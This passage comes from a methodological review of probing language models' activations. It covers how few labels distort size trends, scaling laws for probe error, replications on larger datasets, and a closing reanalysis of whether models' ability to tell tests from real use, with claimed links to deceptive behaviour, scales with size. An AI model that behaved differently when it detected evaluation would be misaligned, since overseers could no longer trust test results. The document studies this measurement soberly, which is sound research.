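| 100 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.076 | 0.26 |
| Floor | 0.17 | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.22 |

Doubling the size of the model seems to lower the error by about 2.5 percent with 100 labels and by 17 percent with 10,000. At the floor, where more labels no longer lower the error, the reduction is 14 percent. The reduction is larger at 10,000 labels because the largest model has nearly reached its floor, while the smallest still has a third of the way to go.

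The number of labels also changes the shape of the trend with model size. At 100 labels the AUROCs are 0.51, 0.53 and 0.59, and a researcher could easily conclude that the property appears only in models larger than seven billion parameters. At the floor the AUROCs are 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94, with no sign of a threshold.

Part of this distortion would remain even if all models learned at the same speed. If two probes both have a share f of the distance left to cover, the difference between their errors is

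(1 − f)(E₁ − E₂)

where E₁ and E₂ are the two floors. When 90 percent of the distance remains, only a tenth of the real difference is visible.

The last-token probe is closer to the probes used in small studies, and it learns from far fewer labels. Its halfway points on the truth set are 1,788 labels at 0.5 billion parameters, 99 at 7 billion and 15 at 72 billion. Its error also falls more gradually, so Wu and Wei raised both B and D√N in the label law to a power g. On Qwen2.5, B is 304 and g is 0.61. The error floors are about 0.26 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. At 100 labels, the law gives errors of about 0.43 and 0.21. The apparent exponent between them is 0.14, half the 0.28 that Wu and Wei measured with a million labels. The distortion is smaller than with CC++ but still large. Wu and Wei did not test the difference of means, so neither set of constants applies directly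 to that method.

What counts as a small number of labels depends heavily on the property. The next table shows how many labels the CC++ probe needed to reach an error of 0.20, read from the measured curves rather than the fitted law.

| Dataset | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 600 | 96 | 32 or fewer |
| Prompt injection | 2,700 | 250 | 34 |
| Sycophancy | 5,200 | 870 | 280 |
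| Policy violation | 200,000 | 2,600 | 1,100 |
| Truth | 310,000 | 6,200 | 480 |
| Jailbreak | 430,000 | 5,000 | 540 |

With the 406 labels from a 203-pair study, the 72-billion-parameter model would pass the 0.20 mark on three datasets and the 0.5-billion-parameter model on none. To reach it, the smaller model would need 200 more labels for harmful requests and several hundred thousand more for truth, because 0.20 is close to its floor for truth.

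Even with a million labels, none of the four Qwen2.5 models up to seven billion parameters reached an error of 0.10 on the truth set, while the 14-billion model needed 17,000 labels and the 72-billion model 2,900. Whether to collect more labels or move to a larger model therefore depends on how close the target error is to the smaller model's floor. If compute is measured as the number of parameters times the number of labels, covering a given share of the distance to the floor takes more compute on a larger model, because the number of labels needed falls only with the square root of size. The larger model takes less compute to reach the same error when that error is near the smaller model's floor.

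In one example, the laws predicted that reaching an error of 0.13 on the truth set would take 14,900 labels on the 7-billion-parameter model and 7,230 on the 14-billion-parameter model. The corresponding costs are about 113,000 and 107,000, and the measurements confirmed that the larger model was cheaper. The laws correctly predicted the cheaper option in 33 of the 45 cases with a clear answer. The best alternative rule, which moves to a larger model once the learning curve has flattened, did so in 26.

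### How well the laws fit

The size law fits closely, with each of the seven Qwen2.5 models within 0.012 of the line. The label law fits less well, with a typical miss of 0.030 and a largest miss of 0.115 over the 70 combinations of model and label count. Giving each model its own halfway point lowers the typical miss to 0.017, so much of the misfit comes from using one square-root rule for all seven models.

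Some of the law's predictions miss by enough to reverse the order of two models. At 4,700 labels, the law predicts an error of 0.12 for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the measured error was 0.20. The 3-billion model had already reached 0.20 with 3,100 labels, so a study with 4,000 labels per model would have found truth easier to read in the smaller model. With more labels the larger model moved ahead, reaching 0.15 at 6,800 labels, while the 3-billion model needed 8,500. The two probes really did learn at different speeds, so scoring them on more items would not have removed the reversal.

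Other families follow laws of the same form with different constants. With CC++ on the truth set, doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, while B ranges from about 400 in Qwen3.5 to 3,400 in Qwen2.5. The square root is also a compromise across families. When Wu and Wei fitted the power of N in the label law, they got 0.51 for Qwen2.5, 0.64 for Qwen3.5 and only 0.11 for Ministral-3. Larger Ministral-3 models therefore learn barely faster than smaller ones, and the main distortion at small label counts is the simple shrinking of differences.

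Predictions for models outside the fit are a harder test. When the size law was fitted on the smaller models of a family, it predicted the next larger model's error at the largest label count to within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases. Across whole learning curves, the two laws together were that accurate in 47 percent of cases. The laws are therefore less reliable at the small label counts that most probing studies use.

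Instruction tuning also changes the constants. The last-token probe had a fitted B of 16 on the seven instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, compared with 281 on the base models at the same label counts. By that fit, the probe's error gets halfway to its floor with about one eighteenth as many labels on an instruction-tuned model. The laws for the base models overestimated the probe's error on the instruction-tuned models in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. Errors in small studies of instruction-tuned models may therefore be closer to the floor than the predicted errors in the table, at least for truth.

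Models of different sizes may also differ in how long or on what data they were trained, so differences in their probes' error may not come from size alone. During the training of OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error on the truth set fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released model. At the rate measured for Qwen2.5, an improvement that large would take about five doublings of model size.

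### Probes that change places as labels grow

The number of labels also affects which probe looks better, and the number at which CC++ overtakes the last-token probe depends on the size of the model. On the truth set, the last-token probe beat CC++ at every Qwen2.5 size when labels were few, and it led by 0.28 with 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model. CC++ first took the lead at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at 31,623 on the four smaller ones.

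With a million labels, CC++ led the last-token probe by 0.08 on the smallest model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest. Reading every layer and token helps most when the property is hard to read from any one place. The size trend therefore depends on the probe, with an exponent at a million labels of 0.22 for CC++ and 0.28 for the last-token probe. Part of the last-token probe's steeper trend comes from how much it misses in small models.

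A smaller change to the probe produces a similar reversal at label counts closer to those of ordinary studies. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads only the last token with one that learns a weighted average of the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, the last-token probe did better on all three models they tested. The weighted average did better from 316 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model, from 1,000 on the 7-billion model and from 3,162 on the 1.5-billion model. A researcher with 500 labels would thus have chosen the last-token probe for the smallest model and the weighted average for the largest, although the weighted average was better for all three with 10,000.

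Researchers can predict some of these reversals. The laws fitted to the five Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters predicted that the curves of CC++ and the last-token probe would cross at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model, and they crossed at 9,100.

The best layer was more stable. With 100,000 labels on the truth set, the last-token probe's best layer was 64 to 80 percent of the way through each of the seven Qwen2.5 models. Using the last layer instead would have raised the error by 0.084 on the smallest model and 0.018 on the largest, so a study that always probes the last layer exaggerates the advantage of large models.

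### Whether larger models need more labels

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, recommends scaling the amount of training data with the hidden dimension when comparing models of different sizes, which seems to contradict the label law. Carmichael's reason is that larger models usually have more dimensions, so their linear probes have more weights to fit. If this is right, giving every model the same number of examples would make larger models look weaker than they are.

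The evidence for a minimum amount of data comes from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has 896 dimensions. Carmichael trained probes at seven data sizes, from 150 to 1,000 examples per dimension, where an example is one token of ordinary text. The score stayed near that of random or untrained probes below 450 examples per dimension and rose to its full value above 600, so the threshold is between about 403,000 and 538,000 tokens in total.

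If the same threshold per dimension applied to Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, finding the signal there would require 1.6 to 2.2 million tokens. A study with 600,000 tokens per model would find the signal in the small model but miss it in the larger one. This is an extrapolation, because Carmichael measured the threshold in only one model.

Scores below the threshold also varied little between random seeds. On GPT-2, 20 seeds gave a score of 0.282 with a spread of only 0.001. The seeds in this study change only the probe's starting weights, while the activations and labels stay the same, so all the runs can settle on the same poor direction. A researcher who sees such consistent results could wrongly conclude that the data were sufficient. Drawing new training texts for each seed, as Wu and Wei did, is more informative because the spread then includes the noise from sampling the data.

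The two studies differ in almost every part of the setup.

| | Wu and Wei | Carmichael |
|---|---|---|
| Property | label of a whole text, such as true or false | whether the model predicted a token worse than its confidence suggests |
| One example | one text from a contrastive pair | one token in running text |
| Probe | last token at one layer, or all tokens and layers | every token at one layer |
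| Training | penalty chosen from eight values (last-token), or at least 12,000 steps (CC++) | fixed penalty, 20 passes over the data |
| Strength of the signal | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 on truth at the floor | partial rank correlation of about 0.10 to 0.38 in the Pythia models |

Carmichael deliberately chose a property that is hard for a probe to detect. A token's loss measures how badly the model predicted it. Carmichael first estimates the loss from the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector, then trains the probe to detect whether the actual loss was higher than that estimate. On GPT-2, removing the influence of these two quantities lowered the rank correlation between probe score and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. The remaining signal is weak, and neighbouring tokens share so much context that half a million of them contain much less information than half a million separate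 texts.

In Wu and Wei's results, converted to labels per dimension, the last-token probe reached its halfway point at 2.0 on the 0.5-billion model, 0.03 on the 7-billion model and 0.002 on the 72-billion model. From the smallest of these models to the largest, the hidden dimension grew ninefold, while the total number of labels needed fell by a factor of more than 100. A rule that increases the number of labels in proportion to the hidden dimension is therefore wrong for probing truth in the Qwen2.5 models.

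The noise formula for the difference of means shows how both results can be right. If each of d dimensions has noise variance σ² and the average difference between the two sides is μ, the noise-to-signal ratio of one pair is

r = dσ²/|μ|²

More dimensions raise r only if the separation between the two sides does not grow enough to offset them. In Wu and Wei's experiment, larger models probably separated true from false statements much more widely, which more than offset the extra dimensions. Carmichael's signal does not grow with size in this way, since it is present in Llama 1B but not in Llama 3B or 8B. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads all scored about 0.10, although they range from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Six other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Using much more data did not restore the missing signal.

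Differences in training length may also explain the sudden jump between 450 and 600 examples per dimension. Carmichael's probes make 20 passes over the data, so a larger dataset also means more training steps, about 2,000 at the lower end of the threshold and 2,600 at the upper end. Some of the probes with less data may have stopped training too early. Wu and Wei's CC++ probe took at least 12,000 steps even with 32 labels, which rules out this explanation for their learning curves. Training Carmichael's probes on the smaller datasets for as many steps as on the larger ones would show how much of the threshold comes from the amount of data.

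Giving models the same number of labels per dimension also biases a comparison. The 72-billion-parameter model has about nine times the dimension of the 0.5-billion one, so it would get 914 labels if the smaller model got 100. Under the CC++ laws, the smaller model's error would be 0.49 and the larger model's 0.19. The extra labels alone would raise the apparent exponent relating error to model size from 0.04 to 0.19. It is safer to compare the models where their learning curves have flattened or, if the labels run out first, to claim a ranking only for that label count.

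### The claim that abstract concepts need a large hidden dimension

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, hypothesise that a model can represent an abstract concept along a straight line only if its activations have enough dimensions. This would be a threshold in the model instead of in the data. They tested the hypothesis with short descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant situations, such as a message from a crush or a friend who fails to show up.

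The researchers plotted the activations of four models along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the activations vary most. At the last layer, the pleasant and unpleasant prompts formed separate clusters in the two models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in the two smaller ones. The researchers also trained linear probes on models of different families and sizes. The probes were clearly more accurate on unseen emotions in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in those with fewer.

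Four models are very few for a claim about a threshold. If separation had nothing to do with dimension, the two models with clear clusters would still have the two largest dimensions one time in six. Only the two Qwen models come from the same family, and GPT-2 XL is several years older than the other three, so dimension varies along with training data and parameter count. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix on the emotion probe gives the number of prompts used for that probe, so readers can't work out a margin of error for the accuracies or tell how far each learning curve had progressed.

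Too few labels can produce an apparent threshold in model size. In the CC++ laws, 100 labels leave the small models near chance and lift only the largest clearly above it, even though the floor falls smoothly with size. Teo and colleagues also trained all their probes on the last layer, which put small models at a disadvantage on Wu and Wei's truth set.

The plots are weaker evidence than the probes, because two classes can overlap in the first two principal components and still be separable along another direction. Teo and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests overlapped in the two-dimensional plot for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, but adding the third component allowed a plane to separate them.

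Their theoretical argument bounds the capacity of linear classifiers, meaning how well they can fit arbitrary labels. For D dimensions and N examples, the bound grows in proportion to √(D/N). This helps explain why almost any labels are separable when dimensions outnumber texts. The bound applies equally to random labels, so it does not show that the model represents a concept.

Wu and Wei, using far more data, found no such threshold for truth. Their seven Qwen2.5 models have hidden dimensions from 896 to 8,192, and the errors follow a single smooth line. CC++ reached an AUROC of 0.82 even on the smallest model. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have the same hidden dimension, 5,120, yet the last-token probe had a lower error on the larger one. These results don't settle the original claim, which was about emotion, but they show that a probe can read an abstract property from a model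 with well under 2,000 dimensions.

In the same paper, Teo and colleagues found further supporting evidence when they computed a difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless requests in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and used it to steer the model. The steered model refused only 1 percent of harmful requests but 91 percent of harmless ones. A single direction thus strongly affected refusal in a model well below the proposed threshold.

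Dimension may still have a gradual effect. When Wu and Wei predicted the error of left-out models across families, using the hidden dimension worked about as well as using the number of parameters over all six datasets, and slightly better on truth. The two quantities rise together in most model families, so separating their effects would require models that differ in only one of them.

### How little a few models can establish

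With a perfect probe and unlimited labels, a size trend would still have only one point per model. The usual test of a correlation r over n models computes

t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²)

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The table shows how strong a correlation must be to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test.

| Models | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.950 |
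| 6 | 0.811 |
| 11 | 0.602 |
| 16 | 0.497 |

With four models, a linear correlation is significant only if the points lie almost exactly on a line. A rank test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. Four models have 24 possible orders, and two are perfectly increasing or decreasing, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

Noise in the scores makes such a correlation hard to reach even when the trend is real. At 406 labels, the CC++ laws give AUROCs of about 0.53, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.60 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The standard deviation of these values is 0.03, about the same as the standard error of an AUROC this close to chance when it is scored on 400 items. If the errors are independent between models, the measured correlation with size would typically be around 0.7, far below the required 0.95, so a study of these four models would usually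 miss the trend.

A slope fitted to a few models is unreliable even when their scores are very precise. Wu and Wei refitted the size law to every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes, using CC++ with a million labels on the truth set.

| Sizes in the run | Number of runs | Range of the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
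| 7 | 1 | 0.22 |

In one of the six pairs of models neighbouring in size, the larger model had the higher error. The slope settled only once the models spanned about a tenfold range in size. When the researchers instead kept all seven models and resampled the three seeds, the exponent stayed between 0.205 and 0.225 in 90 percent of resamples. That interval includes only the noise from training the probes, not the larger uncertainty about which models happen to exist.

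Testing more models helps, but a moderate correlation can still be ambiguous. In their study of letters in words, Acharya and colleagues tested size trends across 16 models by shuffling the sizes 100,000 times and counting how often the shuffled sizes gave a correlation as strong as the real one. They read the last letter of a word from two places. At the word itself, accuracy correlated at 0.47 with the logarithm of model size, which was not significant (p = 0.066). Just before the model answered a question about that letter, the correlation was 0.73 (p = 0.002).

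A strong correlation can also come from the scale of the measurement. Acharya and colleagues compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. For the last letter, the gap between the two shrank from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest, with a correlation of −0.81. But the probe's accuracy was already 0.99 or higher in the largest models, so it could hardly rise further, and the gap narrowed as the models' answers improved. On the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 1, the correlation was −0.31 and no longer significant. The researchers had committed to a criterion on that scale before the analysis, so they dropped the claim.

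The 16 models come from only seven families, so they are not independent observations. A family that includes only large models can also create a trend by itself. Acharya and colleagues therefore also estimated the slope within families and resampled whole families. The effect of asking the question still grew with model size in both checks.

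## Findings tested again on larger datasets

Few researchers have drawn a conclusion from a small dataset, repeated the work on a larger one and published both results. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the larger dataset often changes the construction set, the scoring set and the kinds of items all at once, and new kinds of items can raise or lower a score. A result that attracted attention because it was unusually high will also tend to fall on any second test, even one of the same size.

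Three studies report results from both a smaller and a larger dataset, with different outcomes. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, describes a pilot result that reversed on a larger dataset. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, enlarged two sets of sentence pairs and got much lower scores. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, found that a gap between two kinds of probe remained after a large increase in training questions.

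| Study | Sizes | Small-set result | Larger-set result | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani | 64 prompts, then 250 | output 0.832, layer probe 0.814 | output 0.783, layer probe 0.838 | construction set, scoring set, some content | reversed |
| Shivagunde and colleagues, negation | 18 pairs, then 750 | 100% (BERT-base) | 55% | scoring set, all content | weakened |
| Shivagunde and colleagues, roles | 44 pairs, then 750 | 56% (RoBERTa-large) | 26% | scoring set, all content | weakened |
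| Merin | 77 questions, then 5,249 for training | single prompts 0.15–0.23, matched prompts 0.92–0.97 | single prompts 0.36, matched prompts 0.96 | construction set, scoring set, content | confirmed |

### A pilot that pointed the other way

A motion diffusion model turns a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into a few seconds of human movement. It starts from random noise, removes the noise in steps, and estimates the finished motion at each step. Ghorbani wanted to know whether the model's layers contain physical information about the finished motion that is not yet in the estimate. One such physical property was dynamic balance, which is how far the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies inside or outside the area under the feet.

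Ghorbani tested two ways to predict the final balance from an early step. One computes balance from the estimated joint positions and corrects it with a straight-line fit, so it has one input feature. The other is a linear probe on the 512 numbers in a layer's activation. Ghorbani scored both by R², the share of the variation in the final balance that a prediction accounts for.

The pilot used 64 prompts with four motions each and held out 12 prompts for scoring. The single feature scored higher than the best layer, 0.832 to 0.814. The main experiment used 250 prompts, three runs of 1,000 motions and cross-validation over all the prompts. The layer probe scored higher in every run, averaging 0.838 to the single feature's 0.783.

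These are text prompts, not contrastive pairs, and the probe predicts a number instead of a class, but the mechanism is the same as in the earlier reversals between probe types. The single feature has only a slope and an intercept to estimate, so its score stayed between 0.780 and 0.783 at every training size. The layer probe has 512 weights, and it scored 0.553 with 13 training prompts, 0.744 with 52, 0.798 with 100 and about 0.838 with all of the roughly 200. By interpolation, the layer probe overtakes the single feature at around 80 prompts, which is more than the 52 in the pilot.

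The pilot's probe had training examples of only 52 kinds of movement. The training set contained up to 12,480 frames, 60 from each motion, which is many times the number of weights. But frames from one motion resemble each other, as do motions from one prompt, so the frame count overstates how much the training data varied.

The scoring set was also too small. Ghorbani applied the same split as the pilot to each of the three main runs, which use the same prompts and differ only in random seed. The layer scored 0.003 below the single feature in one run, and 0.022 and 0.049 above it in the other two. In the wider test, which used 52 training prompts and scored on all the prompts, the layer was almost 0.04 below the feature. A study of the pilot's size could therefore have found either one ahead.

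The content of the new captions probably did not cause the reversal. The larger set added 186 captions from a public dataset, but the layer probe scored nearly the same on them (0.839) as on the hand-written prompts (0.835).

The larger dataset corrected the order of these two readouts but did not settle whether the layers contain anything extra. The layer's lead came from comparing a trained probe with one calibrated number. When Ghorbani tuned linear and nonlinear readouts equally carefully on both sources, the estimate scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863. Adding the layer to the estimate improved the score by 0.000, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.001. The pilot was not good evidence that the layers reveal nothing extra about balance, although that conclusion was right.

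The ranking of the tuned readouts may change with more data. With 25 training prompts, the single feature still beat both of them. The tuned estimate led the tuned layer by 0.060 at 100 prompts and by 0.026 at 200, so the layer might catch up. The gain from adding the layer to the estimate varied much less, staying between −0.003 and 0.003 at every size.

Another result in the same paper held up on a larger dataset, but the effect was smaller. When a body jumps, the layers contain information about how fast it will fall that the early estimate lacks. In the main data, only 57 prompts produced falling bodies, and adding a layer raised R² by 0.253, with an interval from 0.060 to 0.505. Ghorbani then ran a separate set of jump prompts, 233 of which produced falling bodies, and the gain was 0.077, with an interval from 0.051 to 0.107. The new gain has the same sign and lies inside the old interval,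 but the first experiment greatly overestimated its size. Part of the change may come from the different prompts.

An interval that excluded zero was less reliable for floating, where a generated body hangs in the air without falling. In a second model, MotionDiffuse, adding a layer improved the AUROC for telling floating from falling by 0.026 (interval 0.007 to 0.055) in data where 50 prompts had airborne bodies. With 235 such prompts from the jump set, the gain was 0.001. Ghorbani computed many intervals without correcting for their number, so a few would exclude zero by chance.

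### Lower scores on larger sets of sentence pairs

The 2023 study by Shivagunde and colleagues uses models that are now mainly of historical interest. It tests what the models write without reading their activations, so it has no probe or construction set. It is still relevant to small contrastive sets because its items come in pairs and its datasets are much larger than the originals.

Both original sets come from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The negation set has 18 pairs such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". The role set has 44 pairs of sentences in which two participants, such as a journalist and some celebrities, swap roles. The model predicts the final word, and an answer counts as correct if the expected word is among its five most probable guesses. The negation scores below cover only the affirmative sentences.

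The researchers had GPT-3 write new pairs in the same style and removed bad ones by hand until they had 750 for each task. They also made 770 negation pairs without a language model, by filling a template from published lists of categories. The table shows five of the 22 models they tested.

| Model | Negation, 18 pairs | Negation, 770 template pairs | Negation, 750 GPT-3 pairs | Roles, 44 pairs | Roles, 750 GPT-3 pairs |
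|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 100.0 | 58.4 | 55.3 | 27.3 | 20.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.4 | 63.4 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 26.1 |
| ALBERT-v2-xxlarge | 100.0 | 42.9 | 45.3 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3 | 94.4 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 44.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Shivagunde and colleagues summarise the change as a fall of 20 to 57 percentage points. That range covers most of the large falls, but BERT-base lost only 7 points on the roles task, and GPT-2 improved on both tasks.

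The small size of the original set cannot explain the drops in accuracy on negation. If BERT-base completes 58.4 percent of such sentences correctly, it would get all 18 right about once in 16,000 tries, so the original sentences must have been easier than the new ones. Chance is an even less likely explanation for GPT-2 XL's rise, because a model that is right 63.6 percent of the time would miss all 18 about once in 80 million tries. The small-set scores come from an earlier paper, so a difference in testing procedure is a more likely cause of the rise.

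The use of GPT-3 to write pairs explains only a small part of the drop in scores, because scores also dropped sharply on the template pairs, which no model wrote. The researchers report a further drop of 5 to 10 points on the GPT-3 pairs, but ALBERT-v2-xxlarge did slightly better on those than on the template pairs.

A more important reason may be that many of the new sentences have several good endings. "A robin is a" could end in "bird", "songbird" or "animal". The researchers asked two people to complete 100 sentences from each new set with one word each. The answers matched the expected word 58.5 percent of the time on the template pairs, 45.5 percent on the GPT-3 negation pairs and only 10 percent on the role pairs. Agreement between the two people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50, 0.45 and 0.07 respectively. A low score on the new role set is thus weak evidence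 that a model misunderstands roles. The researchers did not test people on the original items, so the results do not show how much more ambiguous the new ones are.

Dataset size mattered more for comparisons between models. A test's chance of detecting the difference between the two best models rose from 26 percent on the 44 role pairs to 72 percent on the new pairs. The best model also changed from RoBERTa-large to ALBERT-v2-xxlarge. But on the 770 template pairs, the chance was only 4 percent for the two best models, which were probably almost tied. Those pairs also contain just 23 different target words, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

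The larger datasets also weakened a finding that suggested BERT-base was almost insensitive to negation. The researchers measured how often a model's first guess changed when the sentence contained "not". BERT-base changed its guess in 3 of the 18 original pairs (16.7 percent), compared with 35.9 percent of the GPT-3 pairs and 53.5 percent of the template pairs. Here the small original sample could explain much of the difference, at least for the GPT-3 pairs. A model with a true rate of 35.9 percent would show 3 changes or fewer in 18 pairs about 7 percent of the time. For a true rate of 53.5 percent, the chance is below 0.2 percent.

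Results sometimes stay the same on larger sets with new content. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) started with psycholinguistic sets of at most 25 items per condition, which described people doing tasks with ordinary or unusual tools, or in ordinary or unusual places. It then built larger sets from existing collections, including one in which people had rated how typical each place was. The models' results on these were consistent with those on the small sets. The human ratings make the new items easier to trust than model-written sentences that two people could not agree on.

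### A gap that remained with thousands of questions

Merin studied intermediate values in arithmetic, such as a + b when a question asks for a + b − c. A model might compute such a value without writing it down. Researchers often probe for it at the last token of the prompt and take a failed probe as evidence that the model did not compute it. To test this reasoning, Merin probed for a digit that appears in the question, which the model certainly had access to.

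Merin took 77 word problems and made ten versions of each that differ only in the last digit of one number. Some problems supplied two sets of ten, for a total of 137 sets. A standard probe used the activation from one prompt at a time. A minimal-pair probe used the same method, but Merin first subtracted the average activation of the ten versions from each version's activation. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

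Ouro-1.4B runs its layers up to four times in a loop. On this model, the minimal-pair probe identified the digit 92 to 97 percent of the time, depending on where in the computation Merin read the activation, while the standard probe did so 15 to 23 percent of the time. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary model, the minimal-pair probe was right 75 to 98 percent of the time and the standard probe 12 to 14 percent. A study using only the standard probe would therefore have missed that the digit was present in the activations.

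The standard probe had only 77 distinct questions, which might have been too few. Merin therefore trained it on 5,249 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 others. Its accuracy rose to 36 percent on Ouro-1.4B and 19 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On subsets of the same test questions, the minimal-pair probe scored 96 and 91 percent. The main finding held even though the comparison favoured the standard probe, because Merin used the test questions to select that probe's best result.

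The standard probe's curve on Ouro-1.4B was still rising at the largest sample size. The last doubling of the training questions added 6 percentage points, more than the 5-point limit Merin had set in advance for calling a curve still climbing. If every further doubling added as much, the standard probe would need ten more doublings, or more than five million questions, to match the minimal-pair probe. The study therefore shows a wide gap at these sample sizes but does not show that the gap is permanent.

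Merin then tested two larger models, adding 40,000 questions from another collection, Orca-Math, for a total of 45,249. The standard probe's score rose from 22 to 31 percent on Ouro-2.6B and from 43 to 52 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The 52 percent came from Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, and the probe scored no higher than 29 percent on any other layer Merin tested. The minimal-pair probe scored 79 percent on Ouro-2.6B and 86 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The last doubling of the data added less than 1 point on GSM8K questions but 1.4 to 1.8 points on Orca-Math questions, so data closer to the test questions might have helped more.

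The standard probe does poorly because the digit changes the activation very little. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5 to 7 percent of the spread between questions. Subtracting the family average removes the variation between questions, so the minimal-pair probe also needs few training questions. It scored 87 to 92 percent on Ouro-1.4B with a quarter of them, roughly 15 questions in ten versions each.

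However, the two probes do different tasks. The minimal-pair probe needs the other versions of each test question, so it can't read the digit from a new prompt alone. Merin also built a probe from the averages of the matched prompts and applied it to single prompts. This resembles the usual contrastive recipe, with a matched construction set and unmatched scoring items. The probe was right only 17 to 21 percent of the time on Ouro-1.4B, so matching the construction set was not enough when the scoring items varied freely. The standard probe recovered digits with 96 to 100 percent accuracy on simple questions that differed only in their numbers, such as "What is 247 plus 580?"

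### How few corrections are documented

None of these three studies added contrastive pairs of the same kind to a probing experiment and then withdrew its conclusion, and clear published examples of that are hard to find. Ghorbani's reversal comes closest, but it involved prompts, and the mistaken result came from a pilot, not an earlier publication.

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) describes another pilot whose findings only partly held up, though it studied changes to a model's weights instead of using probes. The researchers ranked the model's components by how much their weights changed for different user personas. With three personas, an attention component in layer 30 was among the top three. With 50, it fell to rank 31, and the researchers retracted their claim about it. They downgraded a second claim to provisional and confirmed a third. The largest changes were still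 in the attention components of middle and late layers, so the general region was more stable than the exact position, as with the peak layer in probing.

Readers know of both pilots only because the researchers published the early results with the later ones. Researchers can easily leave out a pilot that their main experiment contradicted, so the small number of documented reversals is not evidence that reversals are rare.

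Researchers have also corrected probing and related claims for reasons other than sample size. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) studies probes that detect unsafe combinations of an image and a request. Its revision log lists eleven claims that the researchers dropped or revised before submission, none because of a larger sample. The causes included faulty code, comparisons under unequal conditions and controls that could not have worked. One bug put items in the wrong split by matching a list of paired comparisons with a longer list of individual samples. Fixing it changed the scores only modestly but reversed the paper's central conclusion.

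*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) corrects an earlier paper from the same research programme, which had reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times more fragile than early ones. The measure depended on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers, so the raw values were comparable only within a layer. More data would not have exposed this error, which was found when someone reread the published result from scratch.

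## Reanalysis of published studies: does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Chaudhary and colleagues reported that models' ability to tell a test from ordinary use rises steadily with model size. Manek used the same 203 contrastive pairs and the same 400 scoring items but did not report a steady rise. Noël then varied the wording of the contrast and got both results from a single set of models.

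### The power law reported in 2025

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* describes a power law in which the distance between a model's best score and 0.5 grows with its number of parameters. The models were five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one of GPT-OSS. That makes ten, so the stated total of 15 may include some of the Qwen models that the researchers tested but left out of their main analysis. Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that developers could use the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

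The paper's evidence is a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line, and it gives no exponent or margin of error. Noël used the scores the researchers released to calculate a correlation of 0.600 between score and model size. If the 15 models were independent, this would be significant (the threshold is 0.514), but the 95 percent interval would be wide, from about 0.13 to 0.85. Size would account for about 36 percent of the variation between models, too little to usefully predict any one model's score. Models from the same family are not independent, so the true interval is probably wider.

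Some results in the same paper suggested that factors other than size also affected the scores. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The developer's template gave a much higher peak score than the other two, although the model, pairs and scoring items were the same. Gemma 3 27B also departed from its family's trend, with its best score at the third layer.

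The Qwen models did not show the expected rise. Chaudhary and colleagues left them out because of their unusual pattern, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark questions (contamination). They decided this after seeing the results. The abstract of an online post by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues still describes the project as a study of the Qwen and Llama families. The exclusion was also uneven, because Qwen 2.5 32B peaked at the second layer, much like Gemma 3 27B, which stayed in the analysis.

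### More sizes within each family

Manek argued that a trend across model families can hide what happens within them. In Qwen 2.5, the peak AUROC rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and partly recovered in the two largest models. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586.

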